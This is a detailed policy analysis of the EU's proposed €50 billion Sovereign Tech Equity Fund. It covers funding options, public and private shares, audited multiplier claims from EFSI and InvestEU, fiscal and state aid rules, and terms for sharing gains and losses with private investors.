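STEF could start earliest by using unspent money from the current EU budget. The Scaleup Europe Fund began in 2026, under existing law and before the next long-term budget. The Commission could commit money that Horizon Europe or other programmes will not use to a small first version of STEF. It would have to do this by the end of 2027, ten months after it publishes the details, and the purposes of the existing programmes would restrict what the fund could buy. The sums would also be modest, and money that looks unspent often has a planned use. For example, moving €500 million out of a programme that gives companies grants of €2.5 million would mean 200 fewer grants.

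An InvestEU-style budgetary guarantee needs less cash at the start because the EU sets aside only part of the amount it might owe. For InvestEU it sets aside 40%, so a €1 billion guarantee ties up €400 million. If the EIB Group or another partner then loses €500 million of the guaranteed amount, the EU has to find another €100 million. Such losses are quite possible with shares in young technology companies, so it would be prudent to set aside a higher percentage than for a mixed portfolio that includes loans. This would reduce the initial saving. The partner must also have the money to buy the shares.

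The EIB could invest its own resources without waiting for the long-term budget. It answers to the member states' finance ministers and borrows cheaply on the bond markets because investors regard it as very safe. But shares are much riskier than loans. Suppose the bank needs €100 million of its own capital to back €1 billion of loans and €500 million to back €1 billion of shares. Each billion it puts into STEF then uses capital that could have supported €5 billion of lending. The EIB's statute is another obstacle because it allows the bank to take a stake in a company, but "normally" as a complement to a loan or guarantee, which is almost the reverse of what STEF is for.

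A coalition of governments could start STEF without the other member states. The European Tech Champions Initiative began this way in 2023, when Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Belgium joined the EIB Group in committing €3.75 billion. All 27 governments support its second phase, so a small group can start something that the rest join later. However, governments that pay directly tend to want investments at home. If three of them put in €2 billion each, each may expect about a third of the investments to go to its own companies, even if fewer than a third of the best companies are there. National money also falls under the EU's state aid rules, so the coalition would have to show that it invests as a private investor would or obtain the Commission's approval. Money that the Commission manages itself does not count as state aid.

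Of these options, a coalition working with the EIB Group is the most likely to raise several billion euros before 2029. It would work best if the founding agreement reserved a place for the EU and set the terms on which budget money could enter later. The risk is that, by the time the EU joined, governments with little to invest would have had no say in the fund's first purchases or working practices.

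### How failure would show

If leaders have no deal on the long-term budget by autumn 2027, the Council and Parliament will struggle to adopt it and the programme laws before January 2028, and a first payment in 2029 becomes unlikely. The Commission would then probably turn to a guarantee or to national money, so a sudden interest in either during 2027 would be a sign that it expects a delay.

A smaller budget line would be harder to notice, because the €50 billion target isn't in any law and officials can keep repeating it while the EU's contribution shrinks. The cut would show up in the amount that the ECF or another programme reserves for equity. If the unnamed official is right to hope that each euro of EU money will attract up to €6 from other sources, each €1 billion that negotiators remove could cost the fund up to €6 billion of that other money. Another warning sign would be a text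 that leaves STEF to compete for money within a broad category instead of giving it its own amount, since the fund would then have to win its share every year.

The legal basis could end up covering only quantum technology if Parliament or the Council deletes a reference to other critical technologies from the Quantum Act, or if they keep the present clause on quantum companies and pass no second law for the rest. STEF would still exist, and the Commission could still call it a success, but the EU could not invest in AI, chip or biotechnology companies through it. A fund designed for €50 billion would be left with the roughly 70 quantum start-ups and scale-ups that the Commission counts.

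## Dividing the €50 billion between public and private money

The Commission has not said how much each contributor would pay into STEF. The only figure for the mix comes from an unnamed official, whose aim, as relayed by Kommersant, is to use EU seed money to attract private investment and mobilise up to €6 for every euro put in. It is unclear whether the €6 includes the EU's own euro, whether money from the EIB and governments counts towards it, and whether all of it has to go into the fund.

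### What six to one could mean

Taken literally, the remark means that each euro from the EU budget brings in another €6, so the EU pays one-seventh of the €50 billion, or about €7.1 billion. If the €6 includes the EU's euro, the EU pays one-sixth, or about €8.3 billion. For comparison, the Commission planned to pay €1 billion of the Scaleup Europe Fund's €5 billion target. At that ratio, the EU would pay €10 billion into STEF.

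The public share also depends on contributions from the EIB Group and the member states, and nobody has published a figure for these. The table assumes, for illustration, that they total €10 billion.

| Reading of the ratio | EU budget | EIB Group and member states (assumed) | Private investors | Public share | Private money per public euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €6 on top of each EU euro | €7.1 billion | €10 billion | €32.9 billion | 34% | €1.90 |
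| €6 in total per EU euro | €8.3 billion | €10 billion | €31.7 billion | 37% | €1.70 |
| Scaleup Europe Fund's planned ratio | €10 billion | €10 billion | €30 billion | 40% | €1.50 |

On these assumptions, a headline ratio of six to one means less than two private euros for each public euro. The public share depends more on how much the EIB Group and governments are assumed to pay than on how the ratio is read. It is between 14% and 20% if they pay nothing, and between 54% and 60% if they pay €20 billion.

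The table counts money from the EIB Group and governments towards the €6 for each EU euro, whereas Kommersant's wording suggests that all €6 should be private. In that case, the EU and private investors must supply the €40 billion left after the other public contributions, in a ratio of one to six. The EU then pays €5.7 billion and private investors pay €34.3 billion, so the total public share, including the EIB Group and governments, is 31%. Gupta assumes six private euros for every public euro, whatever its source, which limits all public money to about €7 billion. The EIB Group and governments could not then contribute €10 billion, because that alone would exceed the public total.

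The official said each EU euro could attract "up to" €6, so the actual amount may be lower. If it is only €3, the EU would have to contribute €12.5 billion to reach the €50 billion target. If the EU has budgeted €7.1 billion and cannot add more, the fund would reach only about €29 billion.

The ratio is an even poorer guide to the fund's mix of public and private money if it includes what other investors put directly into the companies. Suppose the EU pays €25 billion into the fund, and the EIB Group and governments pay the other €25 billion. If STEF supplies a third of each funding round, the companies receive €150 billion, or €6 for every EU euro. Now suppose the EU pays €8.3 billion, private investors pay the other €41.7 billion, and STEF always invests alone. The companies receive €50 billion, which is again €6 for every EU euro, but the public share of the fund is 17% instead of 100%.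 This wider reading of the ratio is quite plausible, because the EU's largest investment programmes have also counted money that other investors put into the companies.

### What the EU budget can contribute

Cash is the simplest contribution, and the EU can lose no more than it pays. The Italian research institute IAI puts the proposed European Competitiveness Fund at €234.3 billion in current prices. If the EU's contribution to STEF came from that fund, a payment of €7.1 billion to €10 billion would use 3% to 4% of the fund's budget.

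A guarantee would make the ratio harder to interpret. Suppose the EU guarantees €8.3 billion of shares that the EIB Group buys. It could lose the full €8.3 billion but, as with InvestEU, would set aside 40%, or €3.3 billion. The Commission could then describe a €50 billion fund as six times the guarantee or 15 times the cash set aside.

Past guarantees have cost little so far. The European Fund for Strategic Investments (EFSI), which the Commission and the EIB Group launched in 2015, rested on an EU guarantee that eventually reached €26 billion. By the end of 2023, the EIB Group had called on €309 million of it, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025). A study for the Commission projected that EFSI would ultimately cost the EU budget nothing. The auditors found no analysis supporting that projection, which was based on losses and income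 up to 2021, although some guaranteed operations run until 2080. EFSI also guaranteed mostly loans, so its losses are a poor guide to those of a fund that buys shares in quantum companies.

### What the EIB Group can contribute

The EIB could commit several billion euros, but buying shares reduces how much it can lend. Its statute caps outstanding loans and guarantees at a multiple of the bank's capital and reserves, and the bank must subtract its shareholdings from that base. The multiple was 2.5 for many years, and in 2024 the bank's governors agreed to raise it to 2.9. At 2.9, a €5 billion commitment to STEF would lower the lending ceiling by €14.5 billion. The bank also needs extra capital to cover possible losses on shares.

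The EIB classes every equity investment as a "special activity", its category for risks above what it normally accepts. Under EFSI, it made many of these investments with an EU guarantee. The European Court of Auditors describes one equity portfolio in which the EU and the EIB each carried half the risk. In the largest equity programme for smaller growth-stage companies, the guarantee covered 95% of the money and the EIF bore the risk on the other 5%.

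If STEF copied these arrangements, the EU would bear part of the risk on the EIB's contribution. For example, if the EU paid €7.1 billion in cash and guaranteed half of a €5 billion EIB stake, it could lose up to €9.6 billion. A table of contributions would still show €7.1 billion from the EU and €5 billion from the bank.

### How national contributions affect deficit and debt

A government's contribution can count as spending, debt, both or neither under the EU's fiscal rules, depending on how it is made and where the money comes from. The rules set reference values of 3% of annual output for the deficit and 60% for debt. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, decides how governments must record doubtful cases.

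Money that a government pays into the EU budget is ordinary spending and raises the deficit. Buying shares in STEF directly normally would not, because the government exchanges cash for an asset. The deficit excludes such exchanges as long as the government can expect the return that a private investor would require. If it cannot, Eurostat treats some or all of the payment as a capital transfer, in effect a gift, which raises the deficit. That risk grows if governments agree to absorb losses before private investors do, known as taking the first loss.

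The debt rules are less favourable because they apply to gross debt, which does not subtract the value of the shares a government owns. If a country with annual output of €500 billion borrows €2 billion to buy into STEF, its debt rises by 0.4% of output, even if the shares keep their full value. At 3% interest, it also pays €60 million a year, which counts as spending. If the shares later lose half their value, the country still owes €2 billion, but its deficit does not change because the deficit excludes changes in asset prices.

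This could be an obstacle for heavily indebted governments. The rules in force since 2024 generally require a country with debt above 90% of output to reduce that ratio by an average of one percentage point a year. The €2 billion purchase would offset 40% of one year's required reduction. France, which supports the fund, already exceeds both reference values.

Governments can often avoid adding to their debt by using national promotional banks, state-backed lenders such as Germany's KfW and Italy's Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. These banks borrow in their own name, and this normally does not count as government debt unless the bank acts on the government's instructions. But their pledges can take time to become investment. Eight of them offered up to €34 billion alongside EFSI in 2015. By the end of 2017, promotional banks had put €20.4 billion into signed EFSI projects, according to the European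 Court of Auditors' *European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2019). The Commission and the EIB replied that many more projects had been approved and were awaiting signature.

In 2015, the Commission also promised to disregard national payments into EFSI when judging governments' budgetary efforts. It has announced no similar concession for STEF.

### How the EU defines a multiplier

The EU's Financial Regulation defines the multiplier effect as the investment that eligible final recipients make, divided by the EU's contribution. It defines the leverage effect as the finance that reaches those recipients, divided by the same contribution. A company's own money therefore counts towards the multiplier but not towards leverage. One EU loan scheme for research had a target of 9 for leverage and 18 for the multiplier.

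Such ratios can differ widely. For example, the EU might pay €100 million into a fund, the EIB and governments together another €100 million, and private investors €300 million. The fund spends the €500 million on new shares in a chip company, and other investors buy another €500 million of new shares in the same round. The company adds €500 million of its own and builds a plant for €1.5 billion.

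| What the ratio counts | Amount | Per euro of EU money | Per euro of all public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private money in the fund | €300 million | 3 | 1.5 |
| All money in the fund | €500 million | 5 | 2.5 |
| All new capital for the company (leverage) | €1 billion | 10 | 5 |
| The company's whole investment (multiplier) | €1.5 billion | 15 | 7.5 |

All eight ratios are correct, and an official could describe any of them as the money "mobilised" per euro.

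None of them measures crowding in. If the company would have built a smaller, €1 billion plant without the fund, the fund has caused only €500 million of investment, or €5 per EU euro instead of €15. The European Court of Auditors gives the example of a €15,000 project that would have gone ahead at €10,000 without support. EFSI's method credited the programme with all €15,000. The Commission considered this correct because neither the EFSI law nor the method recognises partly mobilised investment.

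### How EFSI arrived at its multiplier of 15

EFSI began with €21 billion of risk-bearing capacity, made up of a €16 billion EU guarantee and €5 billion from the EIB. The Commission expected each euro of this capacity to support €3 of EIB Group financing, and each euro of that financing to lead to €5 of total investment. This multiplier of 15 gave the original target of €315 billion by July 2018. When the EU extended the programme, it kept the multiplier and raised the capacity to €33.5 billion and the target to €500 billion.

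The factor of 3 was an average, and the factor for equity was much lower than for loans. For standard loans, the EIB reported €4 of its own financing for each euro of EFSI money. A guarantee that absorbs the first quarter of the losses can support loans worth four times its amount. For its standard equity portfolio, the EIB reported only €1. Equity still reached a multiplier of about 14, but almost entirely because other investors put money into the same funds and companies.

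STEF would have the same difficulty. The EIB Group cannot turn one euro of EU risk cover into several euros of share purchases as easily as into several euros of loans, so STEF would need outside investors to reach a high ratio.

When the Commission proposed the extension, the auditors warned that the multiplier of 15 might be overstated and that the evidence for the proposal was thin, Science|Business reports in *Plan to add €10B to Strategic Investment Fund not justified*. The Commission called their criticism of the evidence "plain wrong".

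### What the 2019 audit found

By the end of June 2018, the EIB Group reported €299 billion of expected investment from approved operations (95% of the target) and €236 billion from signed operations (75%). The law did not specify which figure counted towards the target. The Commission put the total at €335 billion by 17 July and declared the target met. In the infrastructure and innovation part of EFSI, the EIB had signed €30.5 billion of financing but paid out only €13.6 billion.

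One case in the 2019 audit is especially relevant to STEF because it involves public money invested through layers of equity funds. The EIB invested €125 million in a national fund that invested in growth funds, on condition that the country's promotional bank matched the sum. The EIB's money went to only eight of the 23 growth funds, but the EIB based its estimate on all 23 and reported €3.8 billion of investment, a multiplier of 30. The European Court of Auditors counted only the eight funds and arrived at €1 billion, a multiplier of 8.

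The EIB Group had also invested directly in two of those eight funds. It put €194 million into the three operations and reported €4.9 billion of investment, a multiplier of 25. Without the double counting, the auditors again found €1 billion, a multiplier of 5.

The auditors also surveyed organisations that had received EFSI financing directly from the EIB. Of the 86 that replied, 27 (31%) said they could have financed their whole project from other sources. Most of the 27 chose EFSI because it was cheaper. The EIB's own evaluation had found a similar share, about 33%. Nearly all the operations in the survey were loans, and a company that can borrow from a bank may still have trouble finding an investor to buy €500 million of new shares. The 31% therefore cannot be applied to STEF, although STEF's managers would be just as tempted to finance companies that have other offers.

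The Commission and the EIB disputed several of these findings. They argued that a figure calculated when an operation is approved is an estimate, so it cannot be an overstatement, and that they revise it when the project ends. The EIB also argued that EFSI financing could not replace other financing because it came on different terms. Both institutions said they had corrected the double counting as soon as they identified it. Science|Business' *Auditors say Commission and EIB exaggerated benefits of the Juncker Plan* (2019) reports that the EIB's president challenged the auditors' methods and that the Commission said the auditors lacked "the full picture". Both institutions still accepted the recommendations addressed to them.

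The reply about estimates is partly fair, since nobody can know a project's final cost at approval, but the Commission used those estimates to announce that it had met its target. The reply about different terms is weaker, because a cheaper loan can displace a more expensive one.

### What the 2025 audit found

The EIB Group reported €503 billion of investment by the end of 2022, just over the target. In its second audit, the European Court of Auditors estimated that this figure was overstated by €131 billion, or 26% of the total. Correcting for this leaves about €372 billion and reduces the multiplier from 16 to roughly 12.

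The largest error, €77.4 billion, came from counting investment for financing that had not yet reached any company. Banks and funds still held €7.8 billion of EFSI money, nearly all of it in equity programmes, and the EIB Group reported about €10 of investment for each of these euros. Equity funds tend to hold money for some time because they invest it over several years, so STEF could have €50 billion of signed commitments and only a few billion euros in companies.

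Another €46.1 billion belonged to other EU programmes. EFSI had topped up several existing loan guarantees, and the EIB Group attributed all the investment supported by the combined guarantees to EFSI. Only €3.4 billion of the €5.3 billion in guarantees came within EFSI's limits, so the auditors attributed 64% of the investment to it. Cancelled financing and inconsistent reporting dates account for most of the remainder.

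Despite its criticisms, the audit concluded that EFSI had contributed substantially to closing Europe's investment gap. Among 12 equity fund managers the auditors questioned, 92% thought the EIF's participation had attracted other investors. The sample is small, and all 12 had received EFSI money. The Commission never tested such claims against an estimate of what would have happened without EFSI, and told the auditors it lacked suitable data. The EIB states in its method that cause and effect "cannot be conclusively proven".

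The Commission and the auditors disagree mostly about what to count. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No. 07/2025* (2025), the Commission includes investment it expects from signed contracts, while the auditors include only investment from money that has reached the final recipient. The Commission agreed to publish the signed but unspent amounts and accepted most of the recommendations fully or in part. It also said that the effects of programmes that share the same investment are difficult to separate. Its own evaluation had been more favourable. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission’s ex-post evaluation* reports an expected total of €524 billion as of 2021. By the end of 2023, the reported total had fallen to €495 billion after cancellations.

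### InvestEU, the successor programme

InvestEU replaced EFSI in 2021. It was backed by a €26.2 billion EU guarantee and was expected to mobilise €372 billion in investment. The European Commission's interim evaluation (2024) estimated that the EU-funded part of the programme would mobilise €205 billion, 55% of the expected total, with a multiplier of 14.76. Including money added by member states and others, the estimate was €218 billion for operations up to the end of 2023, with 65% from private sources.

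These are again forecasts for approved operations. *Industry Support at All Costs*, by the campaign group Counter Balance, objects that the Commission's more recent figure of nearly €300 billion also rests on estimates, and that only a fraction of the investment has taken place. Counter Balance opposes the programme's general approach, but its objection matches what the auditors found in EFSI. The Commission does already publish InvestEU's signed but unspent amounts, which is an improvement.

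In a survey for the evaluation, 95% of project promoters said that without InvestEU their project would not have gone ahead, or not as planned. A company that would have built the same plant six months later, or paid slightly more for its loan, could truthfully answer "not as planned". The auditors asked a stricter question about EFSI, whether the company could have financed the whole project elsewhere, and 31% answered yes.

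STEF's six-to-one ratio looks cautious beside multipliers of 12 to 16 only if it also counts investment in the companies. The audited fund case, with corrected multipliers of 5 and 8, suggests that six is realistic when counted that way. But neither EFSI nor InvestEU provides evidence that private investors will put €6 into an EU-backed equity fund for each EU euro. In the audited case, the EIB invested €125 million at the top level, and the other €125 million invested there was also public money.

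### How high the public share should be

The Commission's claim that private investors hold back from very large investments is an argument for a high public share. If investors would readily supply six-sevenths of a €50 billion fund, the shortage of private capital is probably less severe than the Commission says. They might join a large fund with public partners while refusing to back single companies, but the Commission would have to show this.

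With €10 billion from the EIB Group and governments, STEF needs €30 billion to €33 billion of private money, several times the size of any recent EU venture capital fund. Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds could contribute more than venture investors usually do, but none has announced a commitment.

Relying on money from governments and companies also risks leaving the EU with little control over what that money achieves, as happened under the European Chips Act. According to Gupta, the EU directly managed about €4.5 billion, only 5% of the €86 billion the Act was meant to mobilise. The Commission credits the Act with €80 billion of investment, yet it forecasts that Europe's share of the chip market will reach only 11.7% in 2030, against a target of 20%.

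The EU's 2018 plan for AI investment aimed for €20 billion in total from 2018 to 2020, and €20 billion a year after that. The €7.9 billion to €9 billion invested in 2019 was ahead of the pace needed to meet the first target. Gupta also counts this plan as a failure, because investment in 2019 reached only 40% to 45% of the annual target, but that target did not yet apply.

A low public share limits what taxpayers can lose. If STEF lost 40% of its capital and all investors shared the loss in proportion to their stakes, public investors would lose €8 billion with a 40% share, €6.9 billion with a 34% share and €2.9 billion with the 14% share that Gupta's reading implies. Private investors who risk their own money also have a strong reason to reject weak companies and inflated prices. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* warns that a poorly governed fund could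 distort prices or crowd out private funds. That danger grows with the amount of public money available for the same few companies.

The public share of the fund depends on how much private investors commit, as well as on how much public money the Commission proposes. If the EU, the EIB Group and governments commit €17.1 billion, as in the first row of the scenario table, but private investors commit only €15 billion, the fund has €32.1 billion and the public share is 53% instead of 34%. If the rules limit the public share to 40%, €15 billion of private money allows only €10 billion of public money, and the fund shrinks to €25 billion. Such a limit protects taxpayers, but it shrinks the fund further when private capital is scarce, which is when the Commission's case for public money is strongest.

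A better design would let public investors hold a majority at first and require their share to fall as the fund grows. For example, the fund could start with €10 billion, of which €6 billion is public, and then accept more public money only if private investors add at least twice as much. At €50 billion, the public total would be at most €19.3 billion, or 39%. If private investors added nothing more, the fund would remain at €10 billion, and governments would have to decide openly whether to pay for more.

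### Signs of optimistic counting

Overlapping EU programmes are the most likely source of inflated figures. Suppose a quantum company raises €1 billion: €30 million from the European Innovation Council, €200 million from the Scaleup Europe Fund, €400 million from STEF and €370 million from investors unconnected to these programmes. If each programme reports the whole round, the EU can announce €3 billion of investment, although the company received €1 billion and only 37% of that came from unconnected investors. The Commission should report each round once and divide the credit between the programmes.

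Large funding targets already overlap. Besides the €25 billion hoped for from the Scaleup Europe Fund, the EIB aims to mobilise €70 billion for European technology by 2027 through its TechEU programme, according to Stanciuc. An EIB Group investment in a technology fund can count towards more than one such target, so adding these targets to STEF's €50 billion could count the same money twice.

A figure for money "mobilised" is suspect if it doesn't specify the stage at which the money was counted. The amounts approved, signed, paid into the fund and paid to companies all differ, and in EFSI the gaps between them ran to tens of billions of euros. A ratio that improves without any new private money is also suspect. This can happen when the Commission replaces cash with a guarantee and divides by the amount set aside to cover it, or when it starts counting national public money as money that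 the EU has attracted.

Some investors will have decided to invest before STEF gets involved. In one EFSI infrastructure project, the EIB cut its planned loan from 29% to 9% of the eligible cost because other lenders were willing to lend more. It still reported the full cost as mobilised, which gave a multiplier of 53. The EIB replied that the other lenders could not have closed the gap in time without its loan. That may be true, but the multiplier would have been just as high if they could have.

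STEF will probably own too few companies for a reliable statistical test of crowding in. With 30 or 60 investments, a few great successes or failures would dominate any comparison with companies it turned down. The fund's managers could instead record, before each purchase, who else had offered to invest in the company and on what terms, and give the auditors access to the records. EFSI's managers did not collect such evidence systematically, and nobody can reconstruct it years later.

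## Setting the terms for private investors

To raise €30 billion or more from private investors, STEF needs terms they will accept, but nobody has announced any. According to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, fund managers will be watching how STEF shares returns with private co-investors. In the nearest EU precedent, the Scaleup Europe Fund, the Commission takes part "on equal terms with the other investors", according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. The other arrangements below are options from national programmes.

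### Why private investors might decline

The European Commission's *Investor Workshop on Financing European Innovation* (2026), a note for pension funds, insurers and other large investors, reports that European venture capital returned 20.77% a year after fees over ten years, compared with 18.18% in North America. Such averages include estimated values for companies that the funds have not yet sold. They also cover funds that invested much earlier than STEF would. A company worth €25 million can grow a hundredfold, but one worth €2.5 billion, in which STEF might buy a 20% stake for €500 million, would have to reach €250 billion to do the same.

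If the Commission's figures are roughly right, investors are avoiding an asset that already pays more than its American equivalent, and a subsidy would not address whatever is stopping them. If the figures overstate the asset's returns, investors have good reason to ask for a subsidy.

A long holding period raises the total return that investors need. An investor who wants 15% a year must get back about twice the original investment after five years, four times after ten and eight times after 15. Leaving early is also expensive. A pension fund that needs cash after six years would have to find a buyer for its share of STEF, and buyers of such shares usually demand a discount. If the share is worth €100 million on paper and sells for €80 million, the pension fund loses €20 million even if the companies STEF has invested in are doing well.

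Capital rules add a cost that depends on the type of investor. The EU's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a severe market fall. The standard formula assumes that unlisted shares lose 49% of their value, so a €100 million stake ties up about €49 million of capital, before adjustments for market conditions and diversification. For shares that qualify as long-term holdings, the assumed loss is 22%. Banks will eventually need at least €32 million of capital for €100 million of speculative unlisted shares, but €8 million may be enough if they buy the shares under a public programme with significant subsidies and government oversight. EU law sets no such formula for occupational pension funds, but they must keep unlisted investments at a prudent level.

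STEF's legal form could therefore matter as much to a bank or an insurer as its share of the profits. According to the OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs*, reforms that allowed institutional investors to hold venture capital were instrumental in bringing them into the market over the past 15 years.

Investors may also fear political interference. *Understanding Government Venture Capital* (Berger, Criscuolo and Dechezleprêtre, 2025) explains that elected officials may prefer projects with quick results, or use a fund to win the support of influential people. Given STEF's purpose, governments may also insist on selling a company to a European buyer that offers less than a foreign one. Suppose an American company offers €3 billion for a business in which STEF owns 20%, and the best European offer is €2.4 billion. If the European buyer gets the business, STEF receives €480 million instead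 of €600 million, and its private investors bear most of the €120 million difference if they supplied most of the capital.

Some investors want more than a financial return. Berger and colleagues note that banks may hope to lend to the fund's companies later, and that industrial companies can learn about new technology. A chipmaker might accept a modest return in exchange for an early view of a supplier's work, although the supplier may not want to show it to a potential rival. A foundation may value the public purpose but need regular income for its grants. Pension funds and insurers, which have most of the money, care mainly about how the fund divides profits.

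STEF would also approach investors from whom the EU is already seeking money. In September, the Commission and the EIB Group launched a voluntary pact for institutional investors. The Brussels Times' *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups* (2026) reports that 13 investors had indicated they intended to invest in European technology, including through the Scaleup Europe Fund and the second phase of the European Tech Champions Initiative. The EIB Group is opening that initiative to private investors and aims to mobilise €15 billion, according to Financial Investigator's *EIB Group* (2026). National schemes compete for the same money. France's Tibi initiative raised €6.4 billion in its first phase and seeks another €7 billion by the end of 2026, and Germany's WIN initiative plans for €12 billion by 2030. The French and German amounts total about €25 billion, less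 than STEF alone might need from private investors.

### Five ways to share gains and losses

On equal terms (pari passu), public and private investors share every gain and loss in proportion to what they paid in. This is simple, and private investors have as much reason to avoid bad investments as they would in a private fund. Germany's High-Tech Gründerfonds has used equal terms since 2005, with mostly public money. Its evaluators found that companies it backed were more likely to attract later private investment than companies that passed only its first selection round. But the fund makes small investments in very young companies.

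Having public money absorb the first losses suits private investors who could accept a low return but not a large loss. It also weakens their incentive to choose good investments. Berger and colleagues list Germany's WFG among the programmes that protected private investors from losses. The German state covered up to 75% of the WFG's losses from 1975, but the fund still performed poorly.

Capping the public return limits what public investors can earn, so private investors keep more of a large profit, while both still share losses. Australia's Innovation Investment Funds, which began in 1997, used a similar rule. Once all investors had recovered their capital with interest, private investors and the fund managers shared 90% of the remaining profit. The funds gave young companies access to later financing but delivered only modest returns, so private investors gained little from the generous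 split.

A buy-out option lets private investors purchase the public stake at a price fixed in advance, usually the original cost plus interest. They will use it only if the portfolio does well. Israel's Yozma programme and New Zealand's Venture Investment Fund both offered such an option. A buy-out gives the public investor an exit and cash for new investments, but private investors need the money to buy the stake.

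A guarantee, often given for a fee, can cover the same percentage of every private loss, whereas first-loss protection covers all losses up to a limit.

The table applies these terms to a €50 billion fund with €15 billion of public and €35 billion of private money. The figures exclude fees. The cap and the buy-out price are both 1.2 times the public investment, and the guarantee covers half of private losses.

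| Arrangement | Portfolio ends at €40 billion: public / private | Portfolio ends at €75 billion: public / private |
|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | €12 billion / €28 billion | €22.5 billion / €52.5 billion |
| Public first loss | €5 billion / €35 billion | €22.5 billion / €52.5 billion |
| Capped public return | €12 billion / €28 billion | €18 billion / €57 billion |
| Buy-out option | €12 billion / €28 billion | €18 billion / €57 billion |
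| Guarantee | €8.5 billion / €31.5 billion | €22.5 billion / €52.5 billion |

If the fund's value falls by €10 billion to €40 billion, public investors on equal terms bear 30% of the loss, or €3 billion. If they take the first loss, they bear the whole €10 billion and private investors recover their full €35 billion. If the fund's value rises to €75 billion, the public share is worth €22.5 billion, but the cap limits it to €18 billion and the other €4.5 billion goes to private investors.

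### How much the terms can achieve

Even generous terms raise private investors' returns only slightly when the portfolio is weak. If the two outcomes in the table are equally likely and the fund lasts ten years, private investors on equal terms end up with €40.25 billion on average, a gain of about 1.4% a year. Capping the public return raises this to 2%, and having the public take the first loss raises it to 2.3%. The first loss costs the public €3.5 billion on average, yet the private return stays far below what investors would expect from risky companies.

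The effect is small because public investors supply only 30% of the money. If they supplied €35 billion and private investors €15 billion, the same cap would raise the private share of a €75 billion portfolio from €22.5 billion to €33 billion. Special terms therefore benefit private investors most when the fund is mainly public, the opposite of what the officials' six-to-one ratio implies.

Drawing public money first and repaying it last, as some British regional funds did, can raise private investors' annual returns without changing how the profit is divided. If a private investor's €100 million doubles in ten years, the return is 7.2% a year. If the investor invests the money three years later and still receives €200 million at the end, the return is 10.4% a year. The drawback is that the public investor's money is tied up for longer.

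The choice of terms also affects which portfolio investors prefer. For example, a cautious portfolio that is certain to end at €55 billion is better for the fund as a whole than a gamble that is equally likely to end at €35 billion or €70 billion, because the gamble yields €52.5 billion on average. On equal terms, private investors would also prefer the cautious portfolio, which would give them €38.5 billion, compared with an average of €36.75 billion from the gamble. With a public first loss, they would prefer the gamble, which would then give them €42 billion on average. With the public return capped at 1.2 times, the gamble would give them €38.25 billion on average, so they would still slightly prefer the cautious portfolio.

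Equal terms are the best starting point for STEF because they give private investors no reason to prefer riskier investments. If governments restrict whom the fund can sell to, capping the public return is the better concession, because it compensates investors when a portfolio does well, which is when the restrictions cost them most. But governments would have to accept that taxpayers might earn little from the fund's biggest success. Having public money absorb a limited first loss makes sense only if the Commission can show that this would bring in insurers or pension funds that would otherwise stay out.

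### When national money counts as state aid

EU law generally forbids governments to favour particular companies with public money unless the Commission approves the aid or a regulation exempts it. A government gives no aid if it invests as a private investor would. The easiest way to show this is to invest at the same time and on the same terms as private investors who contribute significantly. In a 2007 decision on a fibre network in Amsterdam, the Commission accepted a one-third stake held by two private investors as significant.

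If a national fund and independent private investors each buy €200 million of new shares in a quantum company at the same price, the investment probably involves no aid. But if the government promises to cover the private investors' first €50 million of losses, those investors receive an advantage that may count as aid. The company may also benefit, because protected investors can afford to overpay for its shares.

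Whether an investment is state aid depends on the origin of the money as well as the terms. Money that the Commission manages itself and the EIB Group's own money are not state aid as long as national authorities have no say in how the money is used and cannot direct it to companies of their choice. The Financial Regulation also requires EU financial instruments to be consistent with state aid rules, and the EU's return to be consistent with the way investors share risk. The Commission therefore cannot give away returns without a policy reason.

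These rules favour attaching any special terms to the EU's contribution. Suppose the €15 billion of public money consists of €7 billion from the EU budget, €3 billion from the EIB Group and €5 billion from governments. The EU could take the first loss while governments invested on the same terms as private investors. This would give less protection, because the EU's €7 billion would cover losses only until the portfolio fell to €43 billion.

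The EU's risk-finance rules were written for smaller companies and leave little room for national aid through STEF. The General Block Exemption Regulation allows up to €16.5 million of risk finance per company without prior approval, but only for unlisted small and medium-sized companies, most of them young. Independent private investors must provide between 10% and 60% of the money, depending on the company's stage. The regulation caps the first loss that public investors can bear at 25% of the investment, and gives priority to extra profit for private investors over protection from losses.

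A STEF investment above €300 million would be at least 18 times the limit per company. The current regulation expires at the end of 2026, and its successor may raise the limit, but probably not by that much. Governments can ask the Commission to approve larger schemes under its risk-finance guidelines. The guidelines cover some research-intensive companies with up to 1,499 employees but require evidence of a market failure. Governments will therefore find it easiest to contribute to STEF on market terms.

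### Whether public venture money attracts private money

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) provides the most favourable evidence. It compares companies from several countries by the source of their venture capital. Companies with both public and private backers raised more money than those with only private backers, and much more than those with only public ones. They were also more likely to go public or be acquired, largely because of the extra money. Markets with more public venture capital had more venture-backed companies and more venture capital per company, which suggests that public money did not simply replace private money.

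In an earlier version of the study, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010) found that companies with a moderate share of public funding did better than purely privately funded ones, but those with a large share did worse. The benefit appeared only with venture firms that governments supported but did not own outright. The poor results came mainly from periods when private venture capital was abundant. To check whether public investors had chosen different companies, the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in public funding unrelated to a company's quality. They concluded that hidden differences between companies could not explain the results.

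Canada is the best-known case of crowding out. Its labour-sponsored funds raised money from ordinary savers, who received tax credits for investing. The federal and provincial governments usually gave credits of 15% each, so a $5,000 investment brought $1,500 in credits, according to Investment Executive, and left the saver with $3,500 at risk. If the fund lost 20% and returned $4,000, the saver still gained 14%, so a fund could overpay for companies and still satisfy its investors.

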